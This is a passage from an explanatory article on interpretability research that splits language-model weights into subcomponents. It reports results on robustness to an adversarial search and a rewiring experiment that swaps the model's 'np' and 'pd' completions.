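The most direct way to include the computation is to split up the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with a read vector V, then adds that multiple of a write vector U to the matrix's output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

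The pieces have to add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should be necessary for any given token, and removing the rest should not change the network's predictions. A second network, trained at the same time, estimates which pieces are necessary for each token.

Crucially, the predictions must stay right whichever combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, wholly or partly. Suppose the method split the weights into a separate piece for each stretch of the curve in x and y, and treated only one piece as necessary at a time. The predictions would be right with all the others removed, but if some stayed on, their contributions would make the result too large and point it the wrong way. The requirement therefore rules out dividing the weights according to patterns that exist only in the data. Checking every combination is impossible, so training includes an adversary that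 searches for the combinations that make the predictions worst.

In the x² example, the output weights are already a single piece that reads along (1, 2, 2)/3. If the network divides a curve in its own way, the read vectors should follow that division, because they come from the network's weights. So the method can, in principle, handle all three cases.

Earlier versions worked mostly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues applied theirs to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had 38,912 pieces available and used 9,972, with about 205 necessary for a typical token. When they varied the number available from half to four times as many, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (under a slightly different definition of "in use"). By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence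 that the method avoids the splitting that makes an SAE's size so hard to choose.

The decomposition is far from exact. Running the model with only the necessary pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The model had already reached that range after about 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition does worse against the adversary. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 for setting all the weights to zero. Some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of random interference, but they expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

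One example shows how a less demanding test can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of pieces that still made this prediction found six, and with only those six on, the probability rose to 0.895. The six seemed to form two simple pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting a verb. But when the adversary could switch the remaining pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, so the original six were only a small part of how the model produces the answer.

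### Rewiring a network

If a piece of the weights does one job, we should be able to predict what happens when we rewire it. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested this with a version of the method that needs less compute. It breaks down only the weights used for chosen inputs and leaves the rest as one large remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer model on two unfinished lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model correctly completes with "np" and "pd".

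The method found 248 pieces. Some mattered for only one of the two lines, and removing these erased that line's completion while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. The researchers then chose two pairs of pieces and swapped their write vectors, so that the piece that read "numpy" wrote what the "pandas" piece used to write. After the swap, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". Its predictions elsewhere barely changed, even where it would normally write "np" or "pd".

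This is stronger evidence than most interventions provide. The training had never rewarded swappable pieces, and the researchers tried only these two pairs. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce exactly the predicted exchange in both directions. But the test involved two short, memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that knowledge about the world will probably be harder to edit. A network may also have several mechanisms for the same job, and the method could find one and miss the others.

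Separate runs don't yet agree as well as they should. For the two import lines, two runs on the four-layer model produced very similar read vectors and somewhat less similar write vectors. For the full decomposition of that model, Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the average cosine similarity between a piece and its best match in another run is only about 0.5. This is well above chance, but it means many pieces differ from run to run.

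The method still depends on activations. When the researchers used only the two import lines as data, the pieces reproduced both completions but had large side effects elsewhere. The activations for two lines fill only a small part of the space, and nothing constrained the read vectors outside it. The weights contain the whole computation, but determining how to divide them requires varied activations.
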